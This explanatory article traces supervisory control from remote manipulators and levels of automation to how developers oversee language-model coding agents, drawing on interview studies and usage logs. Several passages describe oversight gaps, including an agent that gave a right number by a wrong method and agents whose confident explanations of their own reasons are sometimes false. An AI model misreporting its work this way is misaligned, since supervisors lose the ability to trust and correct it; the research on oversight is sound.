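# Delegation and intervention in supervisory control of autonomous agents

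## What is supervisory control, and what was it invented for?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine and monitors and adjusts it from time to time, while the machine closes its own control loop. This means that the machine senses the result of each action, compares it with the goal and corrects itself without waiting for a person. A thermostat is a simple example, and a rover that drives itself to a rock chosen by someone on Earth is a more complex one. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1960s for mechanical arms in places people could not easily reach. Researchers later applied it to aircraft, power plants and factories, and it is now one way to think about AI systems that write software under a person's supervision.

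### The delay problem

The first remote arms did not need supervisory control because the operator directed every movement. From the 1940s, Raymond Goertz built pairs of arms at Argonne National Laboratory for handling radioactive material. The operator moved a "master" arm on the safe side of a shielding wall, and a "slave" arm on the other side copied the movement. *Telerobotics*, a 2016 handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, explains that the linkage also carried forces back, so the operator could feel what the slave arm was touching.

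Distance makes it hard to steer a remote arm continuously by watching it move. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967), which set out the idea of supervisory control for a general engineering readership, gives the round-trip time for a command and the returning picture as about 2.6 seconds for the Moon and at least 188 seconds for Mars. Suppose an operator steering an arm on the Moon sees each movement 2.6 seconds after she commands it. The arm's hand looks too far left, so she pushes right, and she keeps pushing because the picture hasn't changed yet. By the time the correction appears on the screen, the hand has gone well past the target.

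Operators who meet this problem tend to settle on the same remedy. They make a short movement blind, stop, wait one full round trip for the picture to catch up, and then make the next. Move-and-wait is accurate and reliable, but slow. Ferrell and Sheridan reported that completion time rises roughly in a straight line with the delay, which can be written as

completion time ≈ time spent moving + (number of moves × round-trip delay).

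In a hypothetical job of twenty moves, the waiting adds 52 seconds on the Moon, which an operator might tolerate, but more than an hour on Mars.

Restoring the operator's sense of touch does not help either. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a later review of research needs for space, explained that the control loop becomes unstable if delayed forces push back on the hand that is steering. Two German experiments in orbit show how delay affects whether operators can use force feedback. The robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993 had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, and its designers left force feedback out of the control loop. A later arm on the International Space Station had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its ground operators could feel what it touched.

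Undersea work has a similar problem. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1,600 metres a second in water. In *Superman*, a 1979 report on an arm for undersea work, Brooks and Sheridan estimated that pictures from a vehicle 1,600 metres down would arrive a second late, and that sending even one coarse frame over the narrow channel would take another two seconds. They cited earlier experiments in which a delay made tasks take at least four times as long.

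### Goals instead of motions

Ferrell and Sheridan tried to reduce the number of moves, because the time a radio signal takes to reach Mars can't be shortened. If each command covers a larger piece of the job, the operator sends fewer commands and waits fewer times. For an arm on Mars, cutting the twenty moves to four reduces the total wait from over an hour to about twelve and a half minutes. But a command such as "pick up that block" only works if the arm has its own computer and sensors to find the block, detect contact and stop closing the hand.

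Their design has three loops. The remote loop connects the remote computer, the arm and its sensors, and works toward one short-range goal at a time with almost no delay. The supervisory loop runs through the operator, who sets the goals, adjusts the machine's settings and, if necessary, guides the arm directly. The third loop is entirely on the operator's side, where a local computer models the remote arm so that the operator can try a command and see its likely effect before the picture from the remote site arrives.

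Why keep the person at all, if the far computer is clever enough to pick up blocks? Ferrell and Sheridan considered a fully independent robot and thought it unsuitable for jobs that nobody could specify in detail beforehand. They also had an argument from computation. Imagine a flat workspace with ten positions in each direction, a pair of jaws that may be open or closed, and two blocks, one of them in the way of the other. A computer that searches for the best sequence of actions has to consider every combination of jaw state, jaw position and block positions:

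(2 × 10 × 10) × (10 × 10) × (10 × 10) = 2,000,000 states.

If a person first says "move block B out of the way" and then "move block A to its place", the computer has to do two separate searches of 20,000 states each instead of one search of two million. A few seconds of human judgement remove most of the work. Modern computers can easily search two million states, but the argument did not depend on the size of the machine. Splitting a job at the right point shrinks the problem, and the person often sees that point at once.

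How many decisions a person should hand over to the machine depends on the delay. Ferrell and Sheridan drew this relation in a sketch that was not based on measurements. In it, direct control is quickest when the delay is short, and as the delay grows, the quickest arrangement gives the machine more of the decisions. Niemeyer and colleagues describe the same range as a spectrum from direct control, through shared control, which combines the person's movements with some automatic help, to supervisory control. Mars rovers are at the supervisory end, since people on Earth define the goal of a drive and the rover reaches it using its own sensors.

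An early simulation at MIT hinted that people would not use automatic help quite as engineers intended. S. G. McCandlish, whose experiment Ferrell and Sheridan describe, had operators move a simulated block from one hole to another using as few commands as possible. After they had practised for many hours, he offered them automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. At first the routines did not reduce the total number of commands. Operators used the help to make the work easier, and did worse on the part they still had to do by hand. When a routine had bugs, they kept calling up the display to check that the system was still working.

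### What SUPERMAN measured

Signal delay is a strong reason to hand over goals to the machine, but it may not be the only one. Brooks and Sheridan built SUPERMAN to find out whether supervisory control was useful for undersea work, and they tested it without any delay, partly because the equipment for delayed and slow pictures was not ready in time. Delay can only hurt manual control, so leaving it out made the test harder for supervisory control.

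The operator watched the arm on television through one or two cameras. The four methods of manual control used a master arm with force feedback, a master arm without it, a joystick that set the speed of movement, and switches. Under supervisory control, the operator moved the arm's hand to the work if necessary and pressed a button, and the computer ran a routine that someone had taught it earlier. The six tasks came from a list of jobs an undersea arm might have to do.

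| Task | Manual methods that supervisory control did not speed up | Errors under supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool | Master arm with force feedback | Fewer, though only slightly fewer than with the master arm |
| Return a tool | Master arm with force feedback | Fewer, except against the master arm with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Master arm with force feedback | Fewer than with any manual method |
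| Sort samples into buckets | Master arm, with or without force feedback | Fewer |
| Open or close a valve | None with one camera; the simpler methods with two | Far fewer |
| Dig | Master arm, with or without force feedback | None, but the master arm also did well |

Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every form of manual control except the master arm with force feedback. This slightly overstates the result, because the master arm without force feedback was also faster than supervisory control at sorting and digging. It is safer to conclude that a computer routine beat clumsy controls on almost every task but beat good ones only on some. Untrained people gained more from it than trained people did, and the largest gains came in fetching and returning tools, where the rack never moved and pressing one button completed the task.

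Only three subjects did four of the tasks, and only one did the valve and the digging. The experienced subject was Brooks himself, who had over 200 hours of practice, and he and Sheridan ran no significance tests on the main comparisons. For the nut and the valve, they calculated the supervisory control time by adding the computer's fixed running time to the time a person needed to bring the hand to the work, rather than running it as a separate condition. The total also excludes the time spent writing and teaching the routine. Including it could reverse the result for a job done once, though it would hardly matter for a job done hundreds of times.

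Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, asked why the master arm was faster, since a computer could in principle copy a person's best movement. They attributed the difference to calculation overhead and to the computer's routines, which followed fixed paths while people adapted as they went. They also noted in passing that subjects complained of fatigue and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests between them, while the supervisory runs followed one another without a break. Their other observation was that supervisory control introduced a new kind of error. In the sorting task, people sometimes pressed the wrong button and the arm carried the sample smoothly to the wrong bucket, which a more capable arm could not have prevented because the error was in the instruction.

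### The definition and the five functions

In a 1992 book on telerobotics and automation, Sheridan gave a strict definition of supervisory control: one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through effectors (motors, grippers, valves) and the task. In his review for space, he described the same relation as one between a supervisor and a subordinate. The person communicates goals, constraints, plans, suggestions and orders, and receives reports of progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. One computer, beside the person, communicates in terms that people find easy to use, and another, with the robot, controls it. He added that the subordinate need not be remote, so the description also fits most of the systems that people supervise today, which are not meaningfully distant.

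Two unrelated things share the name. Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham's supervisory control theory is a mathematical method for constructing a program that blocks some events in a system to keep the system's behaviour within a specification. Industrial SCADA ("supervisory control and data acquisition") systems let operators in a control room monitor and run pipelines, waterworks and similar facilities.

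The 1979 report lists the supervisor's functions as planning, teaching, monitoring, correcting and trusting. Sheridan's later and better-known list keeps the first three but replaces correcting and trusting with intervening and learning. Learning here means the supervisor's own learning, not machine learning.

SUPERMAN's routine for removing a nut shows what each of these involves.

**Plan.** The supervisor decides that the nut must come off and go into a box, and considers what could vary. The box is bolted to the vehicle, so it will always be in the same place. The nut could be anywhere, so the part of the routine that removes it has to work from wherever the hand starts.

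**Teach.** She places the hand on the nut and presses a button to record the position, adds a command to grasp, then turns the hand half a revolution and records that position. The arm then tests whether the nut is free by pulling back slightly and measuring the resistance. If the resistance is above a set threshold, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm moves back, lets go and repeats the turn. If it is below the threshold, the nut is free and the arm carries it to the box.

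**Monitor.** The computer now does the turning and pulling while she watches the picture for trouble the force test would miss, such as a nut slipping out of the grip. A slipped nut offers no resistance, so the routine would register it as a success.

**Intervene.** If that happens she stops the routine. She can guide the hand herself, or change the routine and start it again.

**Learn.** She learns something from the task, perhaps that corroded nuts slip, and can include a different tool or a firmer grip in her next plan. The computer stores the corrected routine under its own button.

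Sheridan connected the five functions by three loops, one inside another. Monitoring leads back to more monitoring, because an odd reading is a reason to look closer. Intervention leads back to teaching, because a supervisor who has stopped the machine usually has to give it new instructions. Learning leads back to planning. The innermost loop may repeat every few seconds, and the outermost only once per job or between jobs. A machine can do more or less of the work before it involves the supervisor, and later researchers arranged these degrees into scales of levels of automation.

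### Agents inside software

Interface agents were invented to save users' time, not to deal with distance. An interface agent is a program that learns a user's habits and acts for that user inside ordinary software. Ordinary software made people carry out every step themselves, by clicking, dragging and typing, while they had more and more mail, meetings and documents to deal with. Users could in principle write rules to automate some of this, but few would take the trouble. The best-known interface agents are Pattie Maes's at MIT, which learned to handle mail and meetings partly by observing what their users did. Learning from observation was meant to remove most of the teaching that a routine like SUPERMAN's requires.

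Such programs sometimes guess wrong about what the user wants or interrupt at a bad moment, but a program that never acts leaves the user with all the work. Research on mixed-initiative interaction took up this problem. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the program may take the next step, depending on who is better placed to do so, whereas in classical supervisory control the supervisor gives the orders and the machine follows them. Eric Horvitz, at Microsoft, treated the program's choice between acting, asking and waiting as a calculation of expected benefit.

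A language-model agent draws on all three lines of work, whether or not its designers had them in mind. A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, developers place it inside an ordinary program, often called a harness, and give it tools for reading and editing files, running commands or searching the web. The harness sends the model the supervisor's instruction, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, in a format the harness can recognise. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer, the harness reaches a limit or the supervisor stops it.

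Before carrying out a requested action, the harness checks its permission settings, which are rules about which actions can go ahead at once, which need approval and which it will refuse. In a typical setup, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to run a command that could delete something. When approval is needed, the supervisor sees a permission prompt, which she must accept or refuse.

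In Ferrell and Sheridan's terms, the harness and its tools close the remote loop, and a failing software test does roughly the job of a touch sensor. The fit is loose because SUPERMAN's routine had every branch written down before the arm moved, so a supervisor could read it through in advance, whereas a language-model agent chooses each action as it goes. The original reason for supervisory control has also mostly gone, because a programmer does not wait 188 seconds to see what is in a file. Ferrell and Sheridan named two other circumstances in which an operator cannot work as if on the spot. One was a poor signal, and the other was an operator with a disability or with other tasks competing for attention. Those competing tasks are the usual reason for leaving a coding agent to work on its own.

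### The basic terms, on one coding task

Suppose an online shop's checkout sometimes applies a discount code twice. A programmer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it, and tells it to leave the payment system alone. This is *delegation*, which means giving an agent a task and some discretion over how to do it. The agent may choose which files to read and how to repair the fault. It would have little discretion if she had told it exactly which line to change and how.

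Ten minutes later she checks on the agent and finds it rewriting the entire pricing module. She tells it to change only the discount function. That message is an *intervention*, meaning any act by the supervisor that changes a running task. She could also have intervened by pausing the agent, refusing one of its actions at a permission prompt, or stopping it.

If she loses patience and writes the repair herself, that is a *takeover*, in which a person takes over work the machine was doing. Takeover is a demanding form of intervention because the job is half finished. She needs to know which files the agent has changed, which tests fail and which explanations it has already ruled out. A *handover* is the transfer of control along with the information needed to use it. A handover can go in either direction. Once she has repaired the function, she may give the agent the remaining tests to write,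 and the agent then needs information about her changes.

Finally, suppose that while looking for the fault, the agent ran a script that recalculated a few hundred stored orders incorrectly. Restoring the old code would not correct those orders. *Recovery* means returning the task and its surroundings to an acceptable state after an error, so it includes finding and correcting the orders, and perhaps writing to customers who have already received the wrong bill.

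## Does the classical account describe people who direct coding agents?

The programmer with the faulty discount code planned, gave instructions, checked on the agent and intervened, so Sheridan's five functions fit her work fairly well. They fit less well if she stops watching, or if the agent's code takes longer to read than it took to write. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) compared Sheridan's scheme with the habits of 19 experienced developers and found seven stages. All five functions remain in some form, but much of the supervisor's effort now comes before the agent starts or after it stops.

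### Seven stages instead of five

All the developers had at least three years of professional or graduate research experience with software and used coding agents regularly. They brought tasks from their own projects, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or adding a widget to an Android app. They worked with their usual tools for about 40 minutes, sharing their screens and thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's five functions and asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent, telling them they didn't have to follow his scheme. Park and colleagues built a first version of their framework from eight sessions. They then checked it against each of the other eleven and changed it where it didn't fit, removing one stage and adding one loop.

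| Sheridan's function | What Park and colleagues found in its place |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, which is now also the agent's first instruction |
| Teach | Teach, which now means only correcting the agent after a review |
| Monitor | Monitor (watching the agent run), Wait (doing something else while it runs) and Review (judging the finished work) |
| Intervene | No stage of its own: developers correct the agent through Teach, take over through Manual Fix, or stop the run and go back to Plan |
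| Learn | Update Assets, an optional stage of writing lessons into files that guide the agent next time |

Planning and teaching merged because the agent accepts ordinary language. SUPERMAN's operator had to translate her plan into recorded positions and commands, whereas a developer can give the agent the written goal, constraints and test of success as they are. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Developers often went through several drafts, with the agent or another AI system suggesting changes, before the agent started work.

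The merger saves effort but removes a check for gaps in the plan. An operator who had forgotten to decide how far to turn the nut would have noticed when reaching for the controls. A coding agent fills such a gap with a guess and continues. One participant said he looked for these guesses during the review because no plan could contain everything he wanted.

Waiting became a separate stage because developers saw it as distinct from monitoring rather than as a lazy form of it. Some planned the next job while the agent worked, and one watched YouTube. Many alternated between reading the agent's output and leaving it.

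Sheridan counted checking results as part of monitoring. This makes sense for a mechanical arm, because watching a nut come off is nearly the same as checking that it is off. Watching an agent's commands scroll past reveals much less about whether the finished feature is what the developer wanted, so participants treated review as separate work, often in several passes. One participant first counted how many tests passed and then tried the feature by hand. If something was wrong, developers either told the agent to fix it or fixed it themselves, usually because that was quicker. In both cases, they then reviewed the work again.

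The third big change concerns learning. Park and colleagues' participants sometimes wrote a lesson in a project file for the agent to read at the start of later tasks, instead of only remembering it for the next plan. SUPERMAN also stored corrected routines, but the arm ran them exactly as written, whereas a language model may give little weight to an instruction in a file. A developer on Reddit complained that written guidance could be "quietly deprioritised once context fills up". He preferred hooks, pieces of code that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work and so don't depend on the model following an instruction.

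### What developers discuss on Reddit

That complaint comes from the second half of the study, in which Park and colleagues used their seven stages to sort online discussions. They collected 41,757 posts from May to August 2026 in three forums, two about particular coding agents and one for experienced developers. A language model filtered out irrelevant posts and tagged passages that matched any of the seven stages. The researchers then read the 102 threads with the most tags, which contained 12,912 comments.

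In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages. A third (366) were about review, 230 about updating files and 204 about planning. Only 73 were about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes. People may write most about whatever annoys them, so these counts are a weak guide to how they spend their time.

At several stages, developers had to make sure the agent did what they meant, hold its code to a higher standard than "it works", and keep understanding a program they had not written. One developer considered any work outside the plan a fault, even if the addition looked sensible. Another sometimes rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

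To reduce this work, developers put more effort into the plan and wrote the corrections they kept repeating into files and automatic checks. Some also handed part of the supervision to other agents. In one setup, a second agent reviewed the first one's code and sent it back until it found no more problems. In another, a relay passed messages between two agents, and stopped and alerted the developer if anything odd happened. This departs further from the classical account than any of the new stages do, because programs now do some of the monitoring, reviewing and correcting that Sheridan assigned to the person.

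The evidence for the seven stages has several limits. Participants drew their diagrams just after hearing Sheridan's scheme, which may have made the diagrams resemble his. Being watched and having to think aloud may also have changed how they worked, and a 40-minute task leaves out projects that last for weeks. The Reddit material cannot serve as an independent test, because the filter selected threads for containing the seven stages and would probably have missed an eighth stage. Park and colleagues describe how developers organise supervision, but they did not measure whether any of these habits leads to better software and leave that question to later experiments.

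### Little watching, much reviewing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and monitoring had an even smaller part in these interviews. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent any task, for instance by listing actions it must never take; working out a plan with it; watching it run; and reviewing the result. This order closely matches Park and colleagues' stages, but some of the agreement comes from the questions, because the interviewers had asked what people did before, during and after a run.

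Most participants never made a point of following the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspected this was because participants gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly. A year later, some of the Reddit developers left agents running for days and said a good plan made this possible. So developers may skip monitoring when a run is too short to be worth watching or too long to sit through. Correcting an agent partway through did not always work. One participant found that an agent given new directions "doesn't get back on track", so she stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

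That left most of the work to the review, which participants found hard. They had a lot of code to read and knew it less well than if they had written it. After each correction, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something elsewhere.

Developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, and many skimmed the output or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong. Developers also trusted the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding they "looked legit". Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is the most worrying shortcut, because people do it when they are least able to spot a mistake.

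Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to check fully. They base this defence on the difficulties developers faced, and did not count the errors that got through. How carefully developers checked also depended on the stakes. One participant read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily take the same care when approving its actions.

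### The right number by the wrong method

Two of these shortcuts would have failed in a laboratory that Passi and Singh (2026) observed for *The Oversight Fallacy*. (Passi also worked on the interview study.) The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary analyses in computational biology. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies.

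The agent's results fell within the permitted error, so a check of the output would have passed them. When the scientists traced its method, they found that it had used data from one fly to represent all the others. By luck, that fly was close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method could have given a badly wrong answer for another group of flies.

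Passi and Singh place such failures in what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can err at either step. It may misread the goal or depart from a sound plan, as the agent did with the flies. A supervisor who reads only the plan misses departures from it, and one who checks only the final number may miss both kinds of error.

They argue that oversight needs four conditions. The supervisor must *know* enough about what the agent can do and how it fails, *observe* enough of its work, have real *control* over what it may do, and be able to *intervene* in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. In the systems they had seen, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, and did less to help people know the agent and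 observe its work.

More data would not necessarily solve this. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. A well-chosen cue can be more useful than a full record. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

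These cases show how a failure can go unnoticed, but not how often this happens. The laboratory team was also looking for faults and examined the runs afterwards rather than supervising them live. An ordinary user with a deadline would probably check less.

### What people do in the usage logs

Logs cover many more people in much less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. But interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

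Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newcomers approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That would be supervisory control much as Sheridan described it.

The agent also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Sheridan's subordinate also reported difficulties to its supervisor, but none of Park and colleagues' seven stages is dedicated to answering an agent's questions.

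Approval and interruption may both have risen for other reasons. Manual approval is the default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may only be people changing a setting. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual and may have supervised differently from the start.

More fundamentally, an interruption rate does not measure how well people supervise. Suppose users interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and 80 of those 90 had gone wrong. They supervised well if 100 turns went wrong in total, but poorly if 400 did. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases, and the logs do not record how many turns people should have interrupted.

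Researchers also cannot tell from the logs whether someone read the output before letting the agent continue. In the sample, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person could often notice just from the time elapsed. Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions.

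Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company interprets this fall as a good sign, and it also interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but the number of interventions alone is not enough to establish either.

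### How a language-model agent differs from a telerobot

Some of these difficulties come from the machine rather than the supervisor. In the philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that Sheridan developed his framework for physical systems, where a supervisor can check the result against clear facts. They argue that closely monitoring an agent defeats the purpose of delegating to it, so supervisors have to set rules beforehand and inspect the work afterwards instead. The developers' habits fit this argument, though the flies show how demanding a proper inspection can be.

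**The agent chooses its own method.** Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. These figures are approximate because a model estimated them from transcripts. A supervisor can control more of the method by writing longer instructions, and the fly laboratory argued about how detailed to make them. A short prompt left the method to the agent, but a very detailed one could contain so much of the scientific thinking that the agent's success meant little.

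**A coding agent's output often has no single correct answer.** It is easy to tell whether a nut is on a bolt, but a program can pass every test and still be, in one Reddit developer's words, "lazy, sloppy, repetitive", and two good programmers may disagree about whether to accept it. Software is still relatively easy to check, because people can run it and see what happens. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so the studies of coding probably show supervision under favourable conditions.

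**The agent's explanation of its actions may be wrong.** One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it still sounded confident. Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanation of its steps can be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to detect. A robot's sensors can also mislead, as with the slipped nut, but developers have no test for an explanation as simple as checking a force sensor against a known weight.

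**Its abilities change with each release.** An arm keeps the same reach until someone rebuilds it, but a new model can give the same coding tool different strengths and faults. Supervisors' knowledge of the old model, and the instructions they have written into their files, may then be out of date. Their habits may change more gradually than the model does. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest Claude Code turns (the top one in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks were part of the reason. A developer may therefore keep checking for faults that the new model no longer has and miss its new ones.

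## How much should be delegated, and who decides?

Whenever a new model changes what an agent can do, its supervisor has to decide again how much to delegate. Engineers have used numbered scales to describe this choice since the 1970s. The best-known scale has ten levels of automation and appears in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms.

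| Level | How the person and the computer share the job |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point of giving the computer an instruction to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, and the person may or may not carry it out |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
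| 6 | The computer chooses an action and tells the person early enough for her to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if she asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides she should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

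A permission prompt is level 5. If the supervisor is at lunch and doesn't respond, a level 5 agent waits for her, while a level 6 agent goes ahead. The lower levels differ in who chooses the action, but from level 7 upward she has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what she is told afterwards.

### One agent, four ratings

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have any level of automation, from none to complete, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. The model's main criterion for evaluating a design is its effect on the person, including their workload, skill, situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what comes next) and complacency (checking the machine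 less than they should). Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria.

Suppose the agent fixing the discount code may read any file, has to propose a repair before making it, and may then edit without asking again. Its ratings on the ten-level scale would look roughly like this.

| Stage | What the agent does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Chooses which files to read; the programmer can look up the list | 8 |
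| Analysing it | Works out the cause and mentions the evidence it considers relevant | 9 |
| Deciding | Proposes one repair and waits for approval | 5 |
| Acting | Edits the files, then lists the changes | 7 |

These ratings are approximate, because Sheridan and Verplank's wording suits choosing and acting better than reading and analysing. The average rating is 7.25, which doesn't show that the agent needs approval for its repair. An agent rated 7 at every stage has almost the same average, but it would choose and make a repair before telling the programmer anything.

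The separate ratings also show where her approval is weak. If the agent never opened the file that applies the discount a second time, it may propose a sensible repair to the wrong function, and the proposal won't mention that file. The fruit-fly agent, which relied on data from a single fly, also went wrong before the final stage. Asking the scientists to approve its next command would probably not have revealed the mistake.

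### Who changes the level?

The level of automation can change during a task. In *adaptive* automation, the machine changes it, for instance by taking over navigation when a pilot seems overloaded, while in *adaptable* (or *adjustable*) automation, the person does. An adaptive system needs some way to assess how the person is coping. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) discusses methods of classifying an operator's state and the history of adaptive automation.

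Adaptive automation can help a person when she is busiest without her having to do anything, but she has to keep track of a division of work she did not choose. Suppose a coding agent stops asking for approval whenever it estimates that the programmer is busy. It interrupts her less, but after an hour without requests she can't tell whether it did nothing risky or stopped asking. With adaptable automation, she knows the level because she set it, but she has to notice when it needs changing, often when she has the least attention to spare. Designers later tried to combine some of the advantages of both, for example by letting an agent decide when to hand a decision back, as in the office-assistant system Electric Elves, or by having the person delegate through a plan she shares with the machine.

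In the late 1990s, *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, described a robot arm whose user could change its level of autonomy while it was working. The arm maintained a test board resembling an experiment bay in space. A person first removed a shielding blanket, because the arm was not dexterous enough to handle it. The arm then took off a hard cover, replaced a battery, tightened two bolts and held crystals up to a camera so a human expert could decide which to replace.

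The software had three layers. The top layer planned the job, the middle layer turned each step of the plan into a sequence of simple actions, and the bottom layer ran the sensors and motors. Each simple action had its own autonomy setting. By default, the software asked before each action whether the person or the robot should do it. The user could also take over all the remaining work or leave it all to the robot, and she could change her mind at any time. The software did not ask about the blanket, because only a person could do that job.

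This question is more useful than a typical permission prompt, which only lets the supervisor allow or refuse an action. A supervisor who refuses still has to work out what should happen instead. The robot's question included the option for the user to do the task herself. She could take control because the arm had gone to the wrong place, because it couldn't find an object, or to stay in practice. Some automation stayed on even at the lowest setting, manual control, where the software kept the arm's joints within their limits.

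Returning control to the robot was harder than handing it to the person. The robot could not assume that things were as it had left them, because the person might have forgotten a fastener or put a tool down at a slightly different angle. Earlier in the project, the robot periodically scanned the whole work area with its cameras, which took time. In the later version, when the robot needed an object, it looked for it if it had not seen it for a while or if an operation had just failed.

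Kortenkamp and colleagues used "adjustable autonomy" more broadly than the definition above, letting the user, another system or the robot itself change the level of autonomy. They described how the system worked but did not report times, errors or workload, so their robot is evidence that people can build this kind of control, but not that it improves the work.

### The case against levels

By 2012, parts of the US military were using levels of autonomy as plans for developing unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that they stop. The board advises the Secretary of Defense, and its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of the levels and called them "counter-productive". The task force also thought the services made too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing and route planning, so it was not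 arguing for less automation.

It argued that the services had misread Sheridan's scale, which describes how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. The services treated the levels as stages of technical progress, as if a vehicle at level 6 were a better version of one at level 5. They also assumed that a vehicle stayed at one level for a whole mission. In practice, an aircraft may hold its course automatically while a person examines every picture it sends back, and the division of work may change for landing.

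The task force argued that this misreading led to bad designs. Developers trying to reach the next level add functions to the machine and pay less attention to the displays that show an operator what it is doing. When the machine meets a situation that nobody planned for, the military needs extra people to handle it. The report said it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. But it attributed this to demand, which had grown from an expected 20 drone patrols to 85 running around the clock, so the figure is weak evidence that scales of autonomy were to blame.

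Instead of levels of autonomy, the Defense Science Board task force wanted designers to state which functions the computer and the person would each perform, for every phase of the mission and every rank of user, from the operator of one vehicle to the mission commander. Designers would also examine five trade-offs, including one between following a plan efficiently and noticing when the plan no longer fits. A coding agent that finishes a long list of steps after the third has made the rest pointless is following its plan too closely, whatever its level of autonomy. The task force offered this framework as a starting point and had not tested it against the scales it was meant to replace.

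Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency (the ability to do a job without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. A large team of engineers controlled them in detail because a mistake would have been so costly. The paper calls this under-reliance, and it calls the opposite problem, giving a machine a lot of freedom when it has little ability, over-trust. The two problems need opposite remedies, but a single level of autonomy can't distinguish them.

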